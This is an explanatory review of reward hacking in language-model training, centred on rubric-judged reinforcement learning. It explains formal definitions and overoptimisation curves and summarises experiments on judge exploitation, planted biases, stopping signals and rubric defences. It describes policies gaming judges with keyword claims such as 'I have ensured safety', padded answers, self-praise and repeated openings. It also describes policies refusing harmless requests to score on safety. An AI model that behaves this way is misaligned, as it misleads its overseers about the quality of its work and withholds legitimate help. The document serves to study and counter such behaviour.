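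The training does not seem to have gone this way, since human readers clearly preferred the trained model's stories for novelty. The voting instructions may be part of the reason, because under them players are meant to suspect stories that are shallow, poorly constructed or unimaginative. That amounts to a short rubric with the model as its judge. An experiment in which voters look only for missing information would show how much of the improvement came from the game itself.

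Without those criteria, the game rewards information coverage, meaning how clearly a text shows that its writer had the whole input. Coverage is a large part of what makes a summary good and a smaller part of what makes a story good. In medicine it can have nothing to do with whether an answer is safe. Suppose most of a model's answers to the bicarbonate question recommend the full 780 mEq. A majority vote would reward that dose, and a confidence reward could favour it because a textbook formula is easy to recite. In a spy game, hiding the patient's weight from one player would expose that player if they could not do the calculation. But a player who recommended 780 mEq and one who recommended a safe 150 mEq would both show that they had read the whole case.

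## What reward hacking means when the target is not fully stated

If a model trained on such a game began to recommend 780 mEq more often, most people would call it reward hacking, because any doctor could explain why 150 mEq is safer. The term is harder to apply to stories when readers cannot say or do not agree on what would make one better. Formal accounts of reward hacking avoid this problem by assuming that a true reward exists, even if nobody can see it.

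### Which rewards can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with the true reward across a set of available policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

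A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing it cannot lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot has to follow a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no list scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

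Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen every day, its daily proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 2. If it cleans the attic and the bedroom on a random 60% of days and nothing on the others, both rewards average 1.2. Switching to the random policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost any proxy reward. They call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. If the available policies include a region in which the action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. This remains true even among policies that score close to the maximum or behave almost deterministically. But if there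 are finitely many policies and they do not all behave alike, every true reward has at least one non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

A language model samples its responses, so the stricter result applies. Suppose three stories are worth 10, 8 and 0 points, and a scorer gives them 10, 2 and 0. The scorer ranks the stories correctly, but switching from a policy that always writes the second story to one that writes the best and the worst equally often raises the average score from 2 to 5 and lowers the average true value from 8 to 5. To be safe, a scorer would also need to get the relative sizes of the differences right. A developer who uses a scorer only to choose among five finished models is in the finite case, where an imperfect scorer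 can be safe.

Nearly every learned reward is hackable by this standard, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to predict what will happen in training. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and that their definition counts policies that training is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a narrower definition. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never a sensible guide, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also doesn't count a policy as hacking if the policy has lost half of its gains but is still better than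 the base policy.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

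They defined the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward, measured from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

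The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both $\alpha$ reflects the gain available and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early.

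Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because it only slows progress, like the randomly flipped rewards described earlier. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers may keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

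*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods. It replaced the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that

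$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among responses and $p$ is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The limit on KL should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so it can rise by about 2.3 when there are ten times as many comparisons. In their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train policies, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

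The same rise and fall can occur in fiction. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes for stories. In one run, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. Judges that reasoned before choosing a story agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is still a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

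Not every run begins with a real improvement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions answered 50% of a held-out set correctly at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. Its answers also scored higher on a measure of how lawyerly they looked. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so staying close to an earlier checkpoint or the starting model does not guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL to compare different training methods.

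### When nobody can write down the true reward

The researchers could draw a curve in these studies because they had chosen a gold model or had an answer key. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) allow for a true reward that nobody has written down yet. They treat it as uncertain but assume that people could specify their preferences if they had enough time. This approach is reasonable for criteria that are tacit or take a lot of work to check. But more time may just produce a separate specification for each side if the criterion is contested, and there may not yet be a preference to specify if it is unsettled.

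*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking more loosely, without numbers, as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". To apply this definition, designers only need to recognise a result they did not intend. They can do this for many tacit criteria, but the definition does not settle whose intentions count when people disagree.

Sometimes the judge misapplies a criterion. The bicarbonate rubric requires an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Suppose the policy writes "this dose reflects partial correction" and the judge accepts that as an explanation, though a doctor applying the same criterion would not. The judge is inaccurate either way, but this is reward hacking only if training has made such answers more common than they were in the starting model.

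A judge can also apply the criteria correctly and still reward a bad result, because the criteria omit something everyone wants. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from judge error by comparing verdicts given with and without the rubric. The fiction experiments by Raychev and colleagues contain a likely example. One policy began 94% of its stories with the same line, yet the gold model rated it highly. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise an opening they share. This is hacking too, because the people who set the reward would recognise the repeated opening as a fault as soon as they were shown it.

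When people disagree about whether the result is worse, whether it counts as reward hacking depends on what the trainers wanted. Suppose 60% of readers prefer ornate prose, 40% prefer spare prose, and a model writes each half the time before training. An accurate preference reward model scores ornate stories $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points, higher than spare ones. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the KL objective, the best policy writes ornate stories 98% of the time. Readers who like spare prose are worse off, but the policy has not exploited a mistake in the measurement of anyone's taste. The trainers have taken the majority's side, perhaps without noticing. A better judge would not solve this, because someone has to decide whom the model should please. If the trainers wanted something for every reader, the reward omitted part of their target, and the policy's behaviour is reward hacking.

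The formal definition can allow for disagreement if each competent person $i$ has their own true reward $J_i$. A change of policy then counts as hacking if it raises the proxy and lowers every $J_i$. A sum of the $J_i$ with positive weights cannot be hacked in this sense, because it cannot rise while all of its terms fall. There are many such proxies, whereas the theorem for a single true reward allows only proxies equivalent to that reward. However, each choice of weights favours different people, so avoiding this kind of hacking does not settle whose standard to use. The test is also lenient, because identical openings would not count as hacking if even one competent person enjoyed them.

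This version works only if people have reasonably stable standards. If a reader starts to like identical openings after seeing thousands of them, the answer depends on when one asks.

### Exploiting the wording of a criterion

Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy the literal wording of a rubric but violate its meaning. They trace it to ambiguous and underspecified language. A word such as "helpful" is ambiguous because its meaning depends on what the user needs, which the prompt may not say. A criterion is underspecified when it states what to assess but not how to tell whether a response meets it.

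Reward hacking has been described as taking three forms, including surface pattern matching and verbosity exploitation. In surface pattern matching, the policy repeats the rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without checking anything. This works only if the judge misapplies the criterion by accepting the claim as evidence. In verbosity exploitation, the policy pads its answers to look complete. The judge may be right that every required point is there, in which case the rubric is at fault for not penalising padding.

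In "criterion bleeding", the policy improves on one criterion by doing worse on another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety. Such a refusal is reward hacking if everyone agrees that the request was harmless. If competent people disagree about where to draw the line between caution and helpfulness, the refusal may just reflect how the trainers weighted the two criteria.

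Shan and Shao present this account as a synthesis of the literature and distinguish it from better-established findings such as over-optimisation. They suggest optimising against several plausible wordings of a rubric, since a phrase that satisfies one wording may fail another. This should help more when a model exploits keywords than when the rubric omits something, because all the wordings can share the same omission.

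More precise wording also has limits. Whether a reply is respectful in Japanese or Korean depends partly on the relationship between the speakers. A judge that ignores honorifics has misapplied the criterion, but people who speak the language may disagree about how formal a particular reply should be.

### A reward that works until it doesn't

A flawed reward can produce real improvement for a long time before the gains turn into losses. In the earlier example of repeated selection, this reversal happened only when the judge became less accurate from round to round. With a third type of story, it can happen even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

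Suppose 30% of a model's stories are good, 69% are plainly bad, and 1% are bad but attractive, with polished sentences and no plot. As before, the judge picks one of two stories, and the model is trained to imitate the picks. The judge picks a good story over a plainly bad one 70% of the time, an attractive one over a good one 60% of the time, and an attractive one over a plainly bad one 80% of the time. It chooses at random between two stories of the same type.

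Let $g$, $b$ and $a$ be the shares of good, plain and attractive stories. The judge picks a good story with probability $g^2 + 2gb(0.7) + 2ga(0.4)$. Since the shares add up to one, this and the corresponding expressions for the other types simplify to

$$g' = g(1 + 0.4b - 0.2a), \quad b' = b(1 - 0.4g - 0.6a), \quad a' = a(1 + 0.2g + 0.6b).$$

The table also shows how often the judge is right when exactly one of the two stories is good, and how often it prefers the current model's stories to the starting model's.

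| Round | Good | Plain | Attractive | Judge's accuracy | Win rate over starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 68% | 56% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 61% | 61% |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 47% | 64% |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 41% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 40% | 69% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 40% | 73% |

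The share of good stories peaks at about 0.84 in round nine and then falls towards zero. By the first equation, it grows while $0.4b$ exceeds $0.2a$, so it starts to fall once the attractive share is more than twice the plain share, which is also when the judge's accuracy drops below 50%. The judge was useful while most of the bad stories were plain, but its selections removed the stories it could recognise as bad. The judge's win rate keeps rising throughout, so a trainer who watched only that number would see no reason to stop.

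Testing the judge before training would not have revealed much either. Of the starting model's pairs with exactly one good story, only 1.4% contain an attractive story. If each story's score is its chance of beating a random story from the starting model, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95, so the judge easily qualifies as a proxy under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, hacking begins only in round 24, when the share of good stories falls below its starting value of 0.30, even though the model has been getting worse since round 9.

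Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. They recommend the $\chi^2$ divergence over KL. For single responses, $\chi^2$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's samples, minus one, and it rises steeply when a rare response becomes common. Between rounds 9 and 20, KL roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.4, while $\chi^2$ increases tenfold, from 2.9 to 29.7. A $\chi^2$ penalty would therefore do more to limit the spread of attractive stories, but trainers would still have to choose its strength without knowing where the peak was.

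Skalse and colleagues warn that early success can lead people to trust a proxy that later lowers the true reward. A panel of readers who compared round six with the start would correctly report a large improvement. That would be a good reason to prefer the round-six model to the starting one, but not to keep maximising the same reward. If the fault were rarer, the early results would be even more convincing. If attractive stories start at one in 10,000, the good share rises to about 0.99 around round 15 or 16 before falling.

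## Reward hacking measured in rubric training

In the example with attractive stories, we could see when training began to do harm only because the example fixed how many stories were good. Nobody knows the true quality of responses in real rubric training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same divergence between reward and quality by having three stronger models grade the responses that a cheaper judge had rewarded.

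Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings. The reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, never supplied rewards.

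On the starting model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the majority of this panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Its mistakes were mostly in the responses' favour, especially in science, where it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward can combine real improvement with exploitation of the judge's mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to do. Every 25 training steps the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. Let $N = 1$ for a criterion that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and let $J = 1$ if all three reference judges reject it. With $w$ as the criterion's weight,

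$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Suppose that, for the bicarbonate question, the training judge newly credits the right dose (weight 1.0), the explanation (0.7) and the reading of the blood values (0.3). If all three reference judges reject only the explanation, the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. If any reference judge accepts it, the rate is zero.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
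| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate would be above zero even without hacking, because a judge that makes random mistakes credits some unmet criteria at every checkpoint as the responses vary. The rate can also rise as real improvement runs out, since the same number of mistakes then makes up a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes that come and go would leave the training reward flat, and under the weak judge it kept rising until the end or very near it. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so credits that the panel rejected must have been accumulating.

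Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger models earned higher rewards from the panel. They trained each configuration only once.

HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned using the physicians' criteria, followed a similar course. The weak-judge model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give 19%. The strong-judge model reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The weak-judge model still finished with a higher HealthBench score than the starting model, so its decline would not count as hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Most of the final gap between the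 two trained models was improvement that the weak-judge model never made, rather than improvement it lost.

### Three ways to credit an unmet criterion

Across the four runs, the training judges credited 53,447 criteria that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described each error. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the bicarbonate question.

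| Error | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and the reason for it, and the response gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning about overcorrection, and the response recommends "careful dosing" |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires a diagnosis of severe acidosis, and the response discusses acidosis in general |

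The first error is striking because the grading instructions told the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same across judges, fields and stages of training. The policy wrote more and more responses that exploited weaknesses the judge already had, and apparently did not discover a new trick late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from rubric grading in general rather than from one model's blind spots. However, one model wrote all the descriptions, under instructions to leave out the subject matter, so the method may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

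### The same judges without the rubric

Under the strong judge, training reward and panel reward rose together, which shows that the policy was meeting the rubric's criteria. The rubric could still omit something important, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the final medical model trained under the strong judge with the starting model on 500 prompts. The judges first used the rubrics and preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they repeated the comparison without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

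They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models judged both comparisons, so the reversal comes from their instructions. For the second comparison, they had to consider conciseness and relevance, and mark down a response that lists many items and gets several wrong. These criteria were likely to favour the starting model, because the trained model's responses were nearly three times as long.

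Even the score for factual correctness depends on length, because it counts errors. A response with one or two false claims earns a 5, and one with three or four earns a 3. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training, responses that met more of the criteria for including something also contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. No physician compared these answers. A patient may well be worse off with six false statements in a long answer than with two in a short one, but the trained model was better by HealthBench's criteria, which physicians wrote. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that the rubrics and the general instructions favour different answers, but weaker evidence about which answers a doctor would choose.

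The composition of the rubrics may explain this. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts, and 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, of which nine each reward a different fact and one rewards having no false statements. An answer with four of the facts and no false statements scores 0.5, while an answer with seven of the facts and a false statement scores 0.7.

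During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The link between this imbalance and the long answers is only a correlation, because nobody has yet repeated the run with more weight on avoiding errors to test whether one caused the other.

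### Planting a known bias

A judge usually has several biases at once, and it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they add a single known bias to an otherwise ordinary rubric judge:

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b.$$

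The clean reward comes from the ordinary judge. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a chosen feature that should earn no reward, and 0 otherwise. The feature could be certain words, a reassuring closing phrase, praise for the response itself or a rigid format. Qwen3-4B was trained on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts that test instruction following, with one of these features as the bias in each run.

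Wang and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which two measures both pass set thresholds: the average gap between the two rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The average gap is 0.5 times the share of all responses with the feature, so the onset marks when the feature became common, whether or not quality fell.

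| Training task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

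The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones. Features with higher ratios generally spread sooner, probably because a policy learning to write good responses also picks up features that tend to accompany them, which the bonus then amplifies. There were only six runs, but this order held within each task.

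Once a feature began to spread, its frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The rigid format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. Doubling the bonus made the format start spreading earlier but hardly changed how fast it spread.

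No hacking appeared in two other runs, which rewarded reassuring closings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover. This fits with GRPO, where a bonus has no effect on a group in which no response earns it. Their explanation is separate from the odds ratio, which does not depend on how common a feature is.

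The last column of the table gives results on HealthBench for the first three runs and on IFBench, another test of following instructions, for the others. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The other two biased runs kept a small part of the clean run's gain. On IFBench, the clean reward raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, and all three biased runs finished below the starting model. In both tasks, the policy began exploiting the self-praise bonus last, and that bonus did the most harm, so a check for hacking at step 400 would have missed the worst cases.

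### Stronger judges

There is good evidence that a better training judge reduces reward hacking. With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed low, HealthBench scores were higher, and overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell less than half as much in both fields. However, the strong judge costs much more to run and must score every response. Its main limitation is that it can only apply the criteria it is given. Rubric-free judges preferred the starting model in all four runs that Mahmoud and colleagues compared.

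Several judges can do better than one if the trainers combine them carefully. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with five different judges. Averaging the judges' scores gave no improvement over the best individual judge. A combination that gave more weight to confident judges and left out responses on which the judges disagreed strongly beat each individual judge on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. Leaving out disputed responses removes some errors, but not those that all the judges make.

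### A signal to stop

If a run improves before it declines, trainers can limit the damage by stopping near the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to locate it without a reference judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, had it write ten responses to each test question, and measured how probable the policy considered those responses with and without the rubric. Their "self-internalisation gap" is

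$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view, the gap moves towards zero.

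The rubric-guided responses are a sensible target because they were already good before training. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not, and training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. In weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak.

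This signal detects when the policy stops learning the rubric, so it misses whatever the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so trainers following this signal would have continued with the medical model, even though the rubric-free judges rated its long answers poorly.

Wang and colleagues tried a different warning method, an AI agent that searches the training logs for a spreading shortcut without access to the clean reward. In the six CHERRL runs with hacking, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read samples at fixed intervals missed the hacking in three of the six. Because all six runs contained a shortcut, this test did not measure false alarms.

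### Dropping criteria at random

A criterion that is rewarded at every step gives the policy a fixed target. For example, the policy can satisfy "well organised" on thousands of prompts by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by removing a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. All the responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

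Averaged over the random choices, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies a response's lead over its group by $1-f$ but leaves the ranking unchanged. What changes is the noise. If $w_k\delta_k$ is the part of the lead that comes from criterion $k$, the variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k (w_k\delta_k)^2.$$

Suppose $f = 0.5$ and a response leads by 1 point before dropout. Its lead after dropout averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 if the lead comes from a single criterion and 0.16 if it comes from ten criteria worth 0.1 each. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for broad improvements than for exploiting one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

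The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the hard subset of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the reference judge's scores.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
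| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the model trained with dropout lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would give a better model than letting the dropout run continue, so dropout is most useful when trainers can't tell where the peak is.

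The medical evidence is also less secure than the science evidence. For a 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the reported medical score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, which is no gain. The gains on ResearchQA are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse still, at 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect the policy was learning to exploit these criteria. Random dropping also helped in the fiction experiments by Motwani and colleagues.

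Rubrics often have more than one criterion for the same quality, which weakens dropout. If each of two near-identical criteria has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so both disappear half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, but ordinary dropout did better in another pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical model. Neither method can reward a quality that the rubric doesn't mention.

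### Attacking the rubric before training

Trainers can look for omissions before a policy has the chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this with a method called RubricArmor:

1. A language model drafts a rubric for a prompt.
2. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious fault.
3. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks under the rubric, and another confirms the fault.
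4. A repair agent revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the faulty response now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The attack and repair steps repeat for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement did not come from longer checklists. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a faulty response.

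They then used the rubrics to train three models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next-best rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor's lead over the next-best method was only 0.3 points.

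These gains suggest that the policies had less to exploit, but the researchers call this "indirect evidence". They did not measure an exploitation rate or track a reference score over a long run. The same language model serves as the attacker, the judge of faults and the repair agent, so a fault it cannot detect will survive every round. A policy in training gets far more attempts to find such a fault than the attacker does.

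### When the judges share a blind spot

The reference judges are also language models, so a similar objection applies to them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80, as did the strong training judge, while the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This supports their ranking of the two training judges. But the experts marked responses from GPT-4 models, which were not trained against these judges, so the comparison does not test the panel on the responses most likely to mislead it.

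Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two judges wrongly accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With both error rates at 20%, reducing $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similarly small effect in 15 open models, whose verdicts they read from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same amount, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations another way, the rate rose slightly.

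Adding more judges does not solve the problem either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At the same level of correlation, the usual formula for correlated votes implies that a panel of three is worth about 1.7 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic grader.

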